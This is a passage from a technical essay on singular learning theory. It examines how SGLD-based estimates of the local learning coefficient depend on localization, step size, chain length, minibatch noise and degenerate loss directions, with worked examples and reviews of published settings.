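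The stated coefficient was wrong, however. In a comment, Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out that the true value is far below 64. Vaintrob agreed, said that Sumio Watanabe, the theory's founder, had pointed out the same mistake by email, and put it down to misremembering a known result. The exact formula appears in Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*. For H hidden units, with q the whole part of √H, it is

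λ = (H + q² + q)/(4q + 2),

which for H = 128 is 260/46, or about 5.65.

We can recover this number by counting volume. Suppose every input weight has size at most ε. The coefficient of x^k in the network's output is then at most of order ε^k. To get the loss below δ, each coefficient has to be below about δ^(1/2). Choose ε = δ^(1/46), so that ε²³ = δ^(1/2). All the coefficients from x²³ upwards are now small enough automatically. Eleven odd powers remain, from x to x²¹, and the fraction of output weights that makes the coefficient of x^k small enough is about δ^((23−k)/46). The exponents of these eleven fractions add up to 132/46. Shrinking the 128 input weights costs another 128/46, and the total is 260/46. (Watanabe's inputs are uniform where Vaintrob's are normal, but the count is the same.)

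The value 64 is correct for a different network, whose input weights stay fixed during training. Watanabe's calculation for that case contains the effective-dimension sum with γ = 1, and every term tends to ½ as n grows. In a larger example with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the coefficient is 500,000 if the input weights are fixed and at most about 13,737 if they are trained too.

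Vaintrob replied to Gerraty that the correction leaves the fundamental issue in place, because a bound on the free energy still holds until the dataset reaches a certain size. But the correction changes that size a great deal. A value of 64 would need all the odd polynomials up to k = 255, so by the rough decay law nβ would have to be around 10²². A value of 5.65 needs only about twelve of them, up to k = 23, so by the same law nβ would have to be at least a few million. The real threshold may be much higher, because the hidden units produce such similar functions that some combinations of output weights have far smaller curvatures than the individual coefficients suggest. But mode counting alone no longer shows that the LLC is out of reach, only that a perfect sampler at nβ = 72,000 would return a value well below the LLC.

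Gerraty also doubted that the example generalizes. In a two-layer linear network, the coefficient can be independent of the width. Gerraty cited theorems in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) that extend this to networks with a softmax output and, under some conditions, to ReLU networks. So the amount of data needed to see the coefficient might not grow with width.

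Linear networks have a separate problem, which Vaintrob described in an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Their coefficient drops when the matrix they have to learn has singular values that are exactly zero, but the singular values of trained weight matrices tend to fall off gradually, roughly as a power of their rank order. Vaintrob argues that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth of the free energy, even to first order. This is the same problem as the missing gap in Pythia-1B. The theory is exact when every direction is either constrained or free, but these spectra have many directions in between.

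### Why a finite-scale number may be the better one

None of this makes the average useless. Vaintrob's complaint is about its interpretation as the geometry of a singularity, and the post calls the estimates themselves "well-grounded". The reason is an identity that needs no limit. Write K for the excess loss over w*, φ for the localizing Gaussian, and t for nβ. With

F(t) = −log ∫ exp(−tK(w)) φ(w) dw,

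differentiating gives dF/d(log t) = t E[K] = λ_exact. So λ_exact is the rate at which the complexity penalty grows with log t at the current scale. Integrating it over log t gives the whole penalty, whether or not λ_exact ever levels off. For someone who wants to know how complex a solution looks with the data at hand, this seems a better target than a coefficient that would only show up with 10⁴¹ examples.

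A finite-scale value is also more stable than the LLC under small changes to the loss. The loss w⁴ has an LLC of ¼. Adding 0.0001w² raises the LLC to ½, because the quadratic term is larger than w⁴ near zero. But at nβ = 72,000, λ_exact is about 0.25 with or without the extra term, which starts to matter only when nβ approaches 10⁸. Real losses probably contain many such small terms, from approximation errors or finite numerical precision, and we can learn little about what the network does from a quantity that jumps when one appears.

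According to *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a good estimator would give interpretability researchers a principled measure of an algorithm's complexity and could help detect unusual inputs.

Unlike the LLC, the strongly localized estimate depends on the units in which we measure the weights. It is set by half the trace of the Hessian, which Ji and colleagues computed in two sets of units. For the MLP block in layer 2, this quantity fell over training from 2.80 to 0.51 when they measured displacements relative to the size of the final weights, but rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when they used the size of the weights at each checkpoint. Both are legitimate measurements of the same network, but a paper that reported only the first would show the opposite trend from one that reported only the second.

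### A negative estimate without curvature

All of this assumes that w* is a minimum. Now take a checkpoint where the loss still has a slope, and to isolate the effect suppose that it has no curvature at all: L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x. The localized posterior is proportional to

exp(−nβ g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²).

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ per coordinate and centre −nβg/γ, so its centre has moved downhill. The average change in loss is g times this shift, or −nβ‖g‖²/γ, and as Cai shows the estimate becomes

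λ_exact = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 30, γ = 200 and a gradient of length 1, the estimate is −4.5. There is no basin here, so the estimate only measures how far downhill the posterior moved before the Gaussian stopped it.

Real checkpoints have both slope and curvature. In the quadratic approximation, a slope g_i in direction i lowers λ_exact by

(nβg_i)² (γ + nβh_i/2) / (nβh_i + γ)².

When nβh_i is far above γ, this reduces to nβ·g_i²/(2h_i), where g_i²/(2h_i) is the checkpoint's excess loss above the bottom of the parabola. So in well-constrained directions the estimate is lower by nβ times the excess loss. At nβ = 72,000, an excess of only 0.001 nats lowers it by 72. This could easily distort a comparison between checkpoints, because the estimate will rise as the network settles towards the minimum even if the geometry stays the same.

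Negative curvature lowers the estimate too. A direction with nβh_i = −γ/2 contributes −½, and the contribution goes to minus infinity as nβh_i approaches −γ. Beyond that point the Gaussian no longer outweighs the downward curvature, so the posterior under the quadratic approximation can't be normalized.

### Measuring the variance instead

The mean-based estimate needs a reference loss, and L(w*) is the wrong one at an unfinished checkpoint. Cai avoids this problem with an idea Toru Imai proposed in 2019. Under the gamma distribution that describes the excess loss near a minimum, the variance of the loss is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also gives λ. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so this estimate doesn't require knowing the loss at the bottom of the basin.

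The slope doesn't cancel. For the purely linear loss the variance-based estimate is +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, the same size as before with the opposite sign. In a quadratic loss, direction i contributes

½ [nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ)]² + (nβg_i)² γ²/(nβh_i + γ)³.

The second term is very small in well-constrained directions, which is an advantage over the mean. However, the square in the first term gives less weight to directions near the cutoff. In the earlier example at γ = 1, the variance would give 179, while the mean gives 305. At a minimum of the loss, the gap between them equals the derivative of λ_exact with respect to log nβ, so they agree only where λ_exact does not change with temperature.

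Random minibatch errors in the recorded losses average out in the mean, but they inflate the variance, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies this error. Cai evaluates the loss on N fresh minibatches at each recorded point of the chain, so the N values at a single point differ only because of evaluation noise. Cai's estimator, SIVE, averages the losses at each point, takes the variance of these averages along the chain, and subtracts the noise contribution estimated from the spread at each point. For any given path, SIVE is an unbiased estimate of the noise-free variance along that path, whether or not the chain has reached equilibrium.

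In a test on the loss u² at nβ = 10,000, the uncorrected estimate was 6.83, of which evaluation noise should account for 6.25. Subtracting that leaves 0.58, compared with an exact target of 0.55 at the step size used and an LLC of ½.

Cai then trained five small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST for 100 epochs and ran five chains at each checkpoint. The standard deviation of the localizing Gaussian equalled the root-mean-square size of the weights, and each evaluation used 512 minibatches of 64 images. The averages over the five networks were:

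| Epoch | Mean-based estimate | Variance-based, uncorrected | Variance-based, corrected | Share of uncorrected value due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

The mean-based estimate is strongly negative at first and becomes positive only between epochs 8 and 9, as expected if the slope dominates early in training. The uncorrected variance falls from each row to the next. The corrected variance reaches a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 in every network, then rises by 28% to 39% by epoch 100. At epoch 40 the noise is about 620 even after averaging over 512 minibatches, so a single minibatch would have contributed over 300,000.

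Cai repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with Gaussians half, twice and four times as wide. The early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. The values depended heavily on the width, rising from 65 to 840 at epoch 40 as the width increased eightfold. The chains' overall spread stayed within about 1% of the Gaussian's width, which suggests that in most directions the loss hardly constrained them.

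To test whether the late rise reflects a change in curvature, Cai computed the full-data gradient g at each checkpoint and subtracted the linear part, g·x, from the recorded losses. The rise then remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. At the main width, the original increase of 48 is the sum of −65 from the remainder, −167 from the linear part and +280 from the covariance between them. The late rise is therefore a reproducible feature of the loss along these chains, but it is poor evidence that the LLC increased.

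## How do step size and chain length enter the estimate?

For a quadratic loss, we can calculate the expected SGLD estimate exactly after any number of steps. Each direction contributes its perfect-sampling value multiplied by two factors, one that increases it because the step size is finite and one that decreases it because the chain is finite.

### Three factors in each direction

Suppose the loss has curvature h in some direction, and let x_t be the chain's displacement from w* in that direction after t steps. With full gradients, the SGLD update becomes

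x_(t+1) = (1 − a) x_t + √ε η_t, where a = (ε/2)(nβh + γ).

Each step removes a fraction a of the displacement and adds fresh noise of variance ε, so the variance of the displacement follows v_(t+1) = (1 − a)² v_t + ε. The chain starts at w*, where v_0 = 0, and summing the geometric series gives

v_T = ε (1 − (1 − a)^(2T)) / (1 − (1 − a)²).

The direction contributes ½nβh v_T to the estimate. Since 1 − (1 − a)² = 2a(1 − a/2) and ε/(2a) = 1/(nβh + γ), the contribution at step T is

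½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) · 1/(1 − a/2) · (1 − (1 − a)^(2T)).

*Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015) derives the same recursion for a one-dimensional Gaussian model.

The three factors after the ½ are localization, which produces the gap λ_exact − λ; step-size inflation, which produces λ_long − λ_exact; and unfinished relaxation, which produces λ̂ − λ_long. Only the last two are new, because the localization factor already appears under perfect sampling.

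Step-size inflation arises because the noise added at each step isn't pulled back toward the minimum until the next one. At a = 1, each step erases the old position and leaves only fresh noise, whose variance ε is twice the correct value. Above 1, the chain jumps across the minimum at every step, and at a = 2 it lands as far on the other side as it started, so the noise accumulates without limit. The step size must therefore stay below 4/(nβh + γ) for the steepest direction. Vollmer and colleagues call a chain stable only if a is at most 1, which also rules out overshooting. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, some runs on deep linear networks failed because the chains were "blowing up".

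Cai tested the inflation factor on the loss u² with chains of 100,000 steps, discarding the first 30%. At a = 0.1 the formula predicts 0.526, and the measured average was 0.528 ± 0.006. At a = 0.2 the formula predicts 0.556, and the measured average was 0.555 ± 0.004. The variance-based estimate is inflated more because the inflation factor enters it squared. At a = 0.2 its target is 0.617, although the LLC is still 0.5.

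For small a, the relaxation factor is close to 1 − exp(−εT(nβh + γ)). It reaches 63% when εT(nβh + γ) = 1 and 95% when this product is 3. When the product is much less than 1, a direction contributes about ½nβh·εT, as it would in a free random walk. In a strongly localized chain it contributes nβh/(2γ), so a short chain behaves as if its localization strength were 1/(εT). A direction contributes its full amount only if nβh is well above both γ and 1/(εT). If no direction meets this condition, the estimate is again proportional to the trace of the Hessian.

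The reported estimate averages the loss over a window of steps. If the window runs from step B + 1 to step T, the third factor becomes

1 − ((1 − a)^(2(B+1)) − (1 − a)^(2(T+1))) / ((T − B)(1 − (1 − a)²)).

The choice of averaging window hardly matters in a relaxed direction. If a direction is still spreading freely, averaging over the whole chain gives half of the final value, while averaging over only the last tenth gives 95% of it.

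Ji and colleagues measured this effect on single heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-1B, using chains of 160 steps. Averaging over only the last 60 steps gave estimates larger than the whole-chain average by a median factor of 1.89. The ranking of the components barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. For a quadratic loss with positive curvatures, this factor can't exceed about 1.62, the ratio of the average step numbers in the two windows. The larger measured factor suggests that the loss rose faster than quadratically in the region these chains reached. In 90.5% of cases, the loss was still rising during the last 60 steps.

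### An example with three directions

Take nβ = 1,000, γ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and T = 1,000, and a loss with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01. All three are positive, so the LLC is 1.5. At the last step, the expected contributions are:

| Curvature | a | Localization | Step size | Relaxation | Contribution | With perfect sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.333 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
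| 1 | 0.005 | 0.999 | 1.003 | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.000055 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.104 | 0.047 | 0.455 |
| Total | | | | | 1.21 | 1.45 |

Localization lowers the total from 1.5 to 1.45. The finite step size raises it to 1.62, almost entirely because of the steepest direction. Stopping the chain before it has fully relaxed then lowers it to 1.21, almost entirely because of the shallowest direction.

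The last two errors have opposite signs, so they can cancel and leave a plausible total. Raising the step size to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ brings the total to 1.49, within 1% of the LLC, but the steepest direction then contributes 0.91 and the shallowest 0.08, when each should contribute 0.5. Someone who tuned the step size to match a model's known LLC could easily settle on this value, which would then give a wrong estimate on a model with a different mix of curvatures.

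The SGLD estimate can also fail on comparisons. Suppose that later in training the loss is twice as steep in every direction. The LLC is still 1.5, and perfect sampling would give 1.48 instead of 1.45. At the original settings, however, the SGLD estimate rises by 31%, from 1.21 to 1.59, because the steepest direction now has a = 1 and contributes 1.0, and the shallowest has relaxed a little further.

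These values are averages over many chains, and the estimate from a single chain varies around them. The contribution of the direction with curvature 1 alone, averaged over the whole run, would vary by about 0.3 from one chain to the next, because 1,000 steps contain only a few independent positions along it. This matters less in a large network, where a thousand such directions would contribute about 500 in total, with a scatter of about 10. Averaging over more chains reduces the scatter further but doesn't remove the effects of the three factors.

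### Changing the step size and the chain length

Changing the step size alone also changes the running time εT, so it affects two errors at once. To separate them, we have to vary ε both at fixed T and at fixed εT. For the same three directions, the results are:

| ε | T | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.048 | 0.0005 | 0.55 |
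| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.513 | 0.316 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.501 | 0.047 | 1.21 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 2.000 | 0.503 | 0.128 | 2.63 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 1.06 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.047 | 1.05 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.667 | 0.501 | 0.303 | 1.47 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 0.667 | 0.501 | 0.455 | 1.62 |

In the first four rows, T is fixed and the total rises with step size. At the smallest step size, only the steepest direction has had time to relax. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that very small steps may "freeze" the chain and give an estimate near 0. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the steepest direction is close to its stability limit and contributes four times what it should.

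The next two rows reduce ε from 10⁻⁵ while keeping εT at 0.01. This removes the inflation in the steepest direction and leaves the shallowest at 0.047. The sampler becomes more accurate, but the total moves further from the LLC, from 1.21 to 1.05, because inflation no longer offsets the shortfall from incomplete relaxation. The last two rows lengthen the chain at ε = 10⁻⁵. The shallow direction then relaxes, and the total rises to 1.47 at 10,000 steps and 1.62 at equilibrium. The estimate at 10,000 steps is closer to the LLC only by chance.

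One way to check for step-size error is to calculate how often a Metropolis test, which corrects for finite steps by rejecting some of them, would accept the chain's moves. Lau and colleagues did this for deep linear networks and found that acceptance rates varied among chains with the same settings, which they attribute to differences in local geometry. But high acceptance doesn't mean the chain has relaxed. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and T = 1,000, the test would accept almost every move, and the estimate would still be 0.55.

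To limit the inflation in the steepest direction to 10%, we need a = 0.18 there, which means ε = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. At that step size, the shallowest direction takes about 75,000 steps to reach 95% of its long-run value. When γ is small, the number of steps depends only on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature we want to count. Raising nβ makes every direction relax faster, but it also requires a proportionally smaller step, so the number of steps stays the same. A trained network whose curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude without a gap, like Pythia-1B, will probably always have some directions that are only partly relaxed.

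One remedy is to give each parameter its own step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested versions of SGLD that set these step sizes from recent gradients, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do. On deep linear networks, these versions gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. The formula suggests a reason. If steep directions take smaller steps and shallow ones take larger steps, their values of a move closer together.

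There is also a general result about the trade-off. Under conditions that ensure the chain converges, Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error of an average over T steps by a constant times

ε² + 1/(εT).

The first term comes from the step size and the second from the limited running time. Their sum is smallest when ε is proportional to T^(−1/3), so a chain eight times longer should use half the step size. This scaling doesn't give the step size itself, because the constant depends on the loss and may be very large when some directions are shallow.

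### Starting away from the minimum, or at another temperature

So far the chain has started at the exact minimum. Suppose instead that the checkpoint lies a distance b from the minimum in some direction, and that γ is small enough to ignore. The contribution becomes

(½ · 1/(1 − a/2) − ½nβh b²) · (1 − (1 − a)^(2T)).

Perfect sampling would also subtract the term ½nβh b². Unfinished relaxation scales both terms equally, so shortening the chain makes a negative contribution less negative and can by itself raise an estimate towards zero.

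If the reference is the true minimum instead of the starting loss, the estimate is too high when the chain hasn't finished relaxing. In one of Cai's tests on the loss a²b², the chain started where nβ times the loss was 16. With the smallest step size, the average over the later part of the chain was still 3.3 after 100,000 steps, while the exact value was 0.43.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates with a different cause. At some high-loss critical points, a badly chosen step size let the chain jump to a lower-loss state. The paper recommends a smaller step size and notes that this requires more steps. If the finite step size caused the jump, reducing ε should remove it, even when the chain is lengthened to keep εT the same. If the jump still occurs in the longer chain, the localized posterior probably puts more mass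 on the lower-loss state, and the smaller step size only delayed the jump.

The value of a also depends on temperature. In the three-direction example, with ε fixed at 10⁻⁵ and T at 1,000, raising nβ from 100 to 3,000 increases the SGLD total from 0.83 to 2.63. With perfect sampling, it would increase from 1.25 to 1.48. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* describes a correction for finite temperature that fits a line to the estimates as a function of 1/log(nβ) and takes the intercept as the LLC. If the step size stays the same, the line will also reflect changes in inflation and relaxation, and the intercept can be wrong even when the fit looks good.

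*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) says that researchers often avoid the theoretical choice β = 1/log n because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. The formula partly explains why. At a lower nβ, the Gaussian term makes up more of nβh + γ in every direction, so the relaxation times differ less. Shallow directions relax sooner but contribute less to the estimate.

### Minibatch noise

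Minibatch gradients add further noise at each step. If s² is the variance of the gradient across examples in a given direction, a batch of m examples gives a gradient with variance s²/m, and the update multiplies that gradient by (ε/2)nβ. The total noise variance per step is ε(1 + (ε/4)(nβ)²s²/m), so the direction's contribution grows by the factor in brackets. If the network's predicted probabilities are correct, s² equals the curvature h. With small γ, the extra term is then about a·nβ/(2m), which is nβ/m times the step-size inflation. The extra term is negligible for nβ = 30 and m = 1,024, but for nβ = 72,000 and m = 500, a direction with a = 0.01 would contribute 72% too much. *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) identifies the same combination, n²ε/m at β = 1, and shows that the variance in a Gaussian example grows rapidly as the batch shrinks. For a quadratic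 loss, the effect shrinks in proportion to ε. For more general losses, *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) reports that a standard method of proof bounds it only by order √ε.

### Reading published settings

Before applying the formula to a published experiment, we have to check how the experiment defines its step size. Cai, for example, multiplies the drift by η and the noise by √(2η), so ε = 2η.

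*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses noise of variance ε and a drift of ε/2, as here. Its chains ran for 4,000 steps with ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, and the first 2,500 steps were discarded. At equilibrium, a direction would start to contribute noticeably at a curvature of γ/nβ, or about 0.0003. (The printed update has γ/2 in place of γ. If the code did too, the value is about 0.00017.) But εT is only 0.2, so directions with curvatures below about 0.17 have not reached equilibrium. A direction with curvature 0.01 would contribute 0.48 at equilibrium, but only 0.02 on average over the recorded steps. How much this lowers the total depends on how many directions have curvatures between 0.0003 and 0.17.

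For some papers we don't have nβ, but we can still compare γ with 1/(εT). The larger of the two is roughly the value of nβh at which a direction starts to count toward the estimate. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives settings for two small language models, and *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) gives them for several toy experiments. Both conversions below are uncertain because the papers' conventions for ε may differ by a factor of two.

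| Experiment | ε | T | γ | 1/(εT) | Stronger limit on shallow directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, transformers for linear regression | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 0.01 | 5 | running time |
| *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, one layer | 0.003 | 200 | 300 | 1.7 | Gaussian term |
| Same paper, two layers | 0.001 | 200 | 100 | 5 | Gaussian term |
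| Lakkapragada, modular addition | 0.003 | 500 | 5 | 0.67 | Gaussian term |
| Same paper, autoencoders | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 1 | 50 | running time |
| Lau and colleagues, longer image-classifier run | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 1,700 | running time |
| Ji and colleagues, one attention head | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 160 | 0.012 | 250 | running time |

The number of steps alone is a poor guide to whether a chain has relaxed. The one-layer language model has chains of only 200 steps, but its Gaussian term is so strong that every direction relaxes within about five steps. Even so, directions with nβh far below 300 contribute almost nothing. The strong Gaussian term also keeps a at 0.45 or above, even in a flat direction, so the step size inflates every contribution by at least 29%. The minimum inflation for the two-layer model is about 3%, or about 5% if γ is 200, as in the paper's table, rather than 100, as in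 its text. A comparison of the two models' absolute estimates would therefore include a difference in step-size bias.

For a single attention head, Ji and colleagues used nβ = 1.77, so a direction would need a curvature of about 140 to relax within the 160 steps. At equilibrium, a curvature of 0.007 would be enough. The choice of γ had almost no effect on these chains because they ended long before the Gaussian term could limit their spread.

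The limits can also change how we interpret a result. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 and found estimates below half the degree, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Lakkapragada's explanation is that restricting the inputs makes different coefficients give the same function. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, so the population loss has no such degeneracy. More likely, many directions are too shallow to count toward the estimate. With inputs between −½ and ½, the curvature of the squared error in the coefficient of x²⁰ is below 2 × 10⁻¹², since x⁴⁰ is never larger than 2⁻⁴⁰. These chains had γ = 1 and 1/(εT) = 0.5, so nβ would have to be above 5 × 10¹¹ for that coefficient to count, and there were only 500 data points.

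## What happens along flat and nearly flat directions?

The formula for the SGLD estimate treats the loss as a separate parabola along each direction. At a degenerate minimum, the loss can also stay constant along a direction or rise only at fourth order, and moving along one direction can make the loss steeper or shallower in others. A constant direction causes no error by itself, but a short chain can badly underestimate the contribution of a quartic one. When moving along one direction changes the steepness in others, the estimate depends on how far the chain moves along it.

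### Constant and quartic directions

If a parameter has no effect on the loss anywhere, moving along it adds nothing to λ̂, however much of its range the chain explores.

In networks, many flat directions come from symmetries. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) examines several of them in trained transformers. For example, rotating an attention head's queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged. Because this is a rotation of parameter space, it also preserves the steepness of the loss in the remaining directions. Some other symmetries change that steepness. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights gives the same function, but makes the loss steeper in some weights and shallower in others.

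A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ should contribute 1/4 to the local learning coefficient. At equilibrium the typical displacement along it is of order (nβ)^(−1/4), and a free random walk needs about (nβ)^(−1/2)/ε steps to spread that far. For w², it needs about (nβ)^(−1)/ε steps. With nβ = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵, that is about 3,200 steps for w⁴ and 100 for w².

Before the loss starts to hold the chain back, the displacement after t steps is Gaussian with variance εt. Its average fourth power is 3(εt)², so the contribution to the estimate is

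3nβ(εt)².

At step 200 this is about 0.012, or 5% of the final value, while the quadratic direction has reached 98% of its final value of ½. In a numerical solution, the quartic case takes about 2,500 steps to reach 95%, compared with 150 for the quadratic one.

Along a quartic direction, the early contribution grows as t², so averaging over the whole chain gives a third of the last value, compared with half for a quadratic direction. This may explain why averaging over only the last 60 steps raised the Pythia-1B estimates by a factor of 1.89, more than the maximum of 1.62 for quadratic directions. Quartic directions would give about 2.0, so a mixture of the two would fit the observed factor.

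More generally, a direction along which the loss rises as w^(2k) contributes 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient, and the chain takes about (nβ)^(−1/k)/ε steps to relax along it. For k = 3 that is 10,000 steps at the same settings. Such directions occur in trained networks. Shirodkar moved the weights of deep linear networks along a direction that training had collapsed and measured how fast the output responded. The measured k was 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07 in networks with three, four and five layers. In a small vision transformer, units that had shut down during training gave k of about 2 with GELU activations and 3 with squared ReLU.

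However, the exponent along a single line doesn't always give that direction's share of the LLC. If a dead unit has one output weight a and one input weight b, the loss is roughly a²b². Along the line a = b, the loss is quartic, which suggests a share of 1/4, but the LLC at a = b = 0, where the two lines of minima cross, is 1/2. Shirodkar therefore adds the values 1/(2k) only for independent directions and uses the smallest value where sets of minima cross.

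Even a long chain will miss a quartic direction if the Gaussian term is too strong. With γ = 200 and nβ = 30, settings from the earlier work on attention heads, w⁴ would contribute about 3nβ/γ² = 0.002 to the estimate at equilibrium. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar problem in low-dimensional slices of a language model. The curvature in those slices was so small that the Gaussian term dominated, so the estimate could not distinguish a regular minimum from a singular one.

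### When one direction changes the steepness of another

The earlier example of a²b⁴, with an LLC of 1/2 at w* = (0, 1) and 1/4 at the origin, shows what can go wrong. (These values are not in doubt: *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact LLC for any polynomial in two parameters.)

For a fixed b, the loss is quadratic in a. Integrating the density over a gives

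∫ exp(−nβ a²b⁴) da = √(π/nβ) / b².

Without the Gaussian term, the long-run density of b is proportional to 1/b². Every point on the line a = 0 has the same loss, but the valley around it is wider where b is small, so more probability lies there. As b decreases, the density stops growing near b = (γ/2nβ)^(1/4), where the Gaussian term begins to limit the valley's width. With nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, this happens near b = 0.05, and about 3% of the localized posterior lies beyond b = 0.5.

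How long does a chain take to get there? Since a settles quickly, we can average over it and obtain an equation for b alone:

db = −(1/b) dt + dB.

Physicists call the drift towards zero an entropic force because it comes from the width of the valley and not from any slope along its floor. Under this equation the average of b² falls at rate 1, so the mean time to reach zero from b = 1 is 1, or 1/ε steps. At ε = 10⁻⁵ the mean is 100,000 steps, but about half the chains arrive within 42,000 steps and about 2% within 10,000. The estimate begins to drift from 1/2 towards 1/4 only after the chain reaches zero.

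The Gaussian term pulls b back towards 1 with strength (γ/2)(1 − b). This pull can balance the drift at some value of b only if γ is at least 8. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 for problematic chains, but most values in that range are too small to hold the chain here indefinitely.

### Did the short chain miss something?

One can argue that it did, because the ideal estimator averages over the localized posterior, and the short chain never visited the region that contains nearly all of that posterior's mass. This region also gains weight as data accumulate since, as Levine notes, the most degenerate neighbourhoods among equally good solutions take up a growing share of the posterior as n increases. The relevant number is 1/4 for someone who wants to know which solutions in this wider region a Bayesian learner would favour.

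The definition of the LLC supports the short chain, because it rules out any ball around (0, 1) that includes the origin. A chain that reaches the origin has therefore left the region where its average should estimate λ(w*). Papers report λ̂ as a property of w*, so the definition seems the better standard. By that standard the long chain's estimate is wrong, even though the chain samples the localized posterior more faithfully.

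But a chain can stay near w* and still give the wrong answer. In the table, the starting point moves along the line a = 0 towards the crossing. The chain uses nβ = 72,000 and takes 3,000 steps with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷. The chain length and step size match those in Lau and colleagues' longer image-classifier runs.

| Starting value of b | LLC | SGLD after 3,000 steps | Perfect sampling, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
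| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | below 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.24 |

At b = 0.25, the loss in a is 256 times shallower than at b = 1, and the chain ends before a has settled. If training moved the network gradually along this line to the crossing, λ̂ would fall smoothly to almost zero, even though the LLC would stay at 1/2 until it dropped to 1/4 at the crossing. The short chain is accurate at b = 1 only because it both moves slowly in b and settles quickly in a.

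In a large network, the drift can also be much faster. Suppose that b controls the steepness of a thousand parameters instead of one, so that the loss is b⁴(a₁² + … + a₁₀₀₀²). The LLC is now 500 at b = 1 and still 1/4 at the origin. Each of the thousand parameters contributes to the drift, which becomes −1,000/b. In a numerical calculation of the average motion at the table's settings, the estimate rises to about 480 within 250 steps, but b then falls so quickly that the other parameters don't spread out fast enough to fill the widening valley. By step 3,000, b is about 0.34 and the estimate has dropped to about 140. To hold this chain in place, γ would have to be at least 8,000.

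So a few thousand steps don't guarantee that a chain stays local. Whether it does depends on how many directions change steepness together, and whether they become shallower or steeper as the chain moves away from w*. Some evidence suggests that they become steeper. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) followed low-loss paths between trained networks and found that the curvature increased away from the endpoints. An entropic force would then push a chain back towards its start, even where the loss along the path is flat. But these paths connect separately trained networks, and a chain can also drift in directions that no such path takes.

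### What Larsson proved

The equation for b above is a version of an example that Larsson works out heuristically for losses of the form a^(2k)b^(2l). The theorem covers a much larger class of losses. In it, a Langevin diffusion starts at a minimum of a loss V, which is zero at its minima and real-analytic (near every point it equals a convergent power series). At low temperature the diffusion can't move far from the set of minima, and Larsson asks how it moves along that set.

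Larsson divides the minima within a bounded region into strata, each of which contains the points with a given LLC and multiplicity. On a²b⁴, the line a = 0 without the origin is one stratum, and the line b = 0 is another, more degenerate one. The proof works with an integral that characterizes the diffusion, called its Dirichlet form:

∫ ∇f · ∇g exp(−βV) dx,

where f and g are smooth test functions and β is Larsson's symbol for the inverse temperature. The theorem says that, as β goes to infinity, this integral times β^λ(log β)^(1−m) converges to a similar integral over the stratum alone. It requires that the test functions vanish near all more degenerate strata and that their gradients be tangent to the stratum. The limiting integral defines a continuous random motion on the stratum. Inside the region, this motion can leave its stratum only by running into a more degenerate one.

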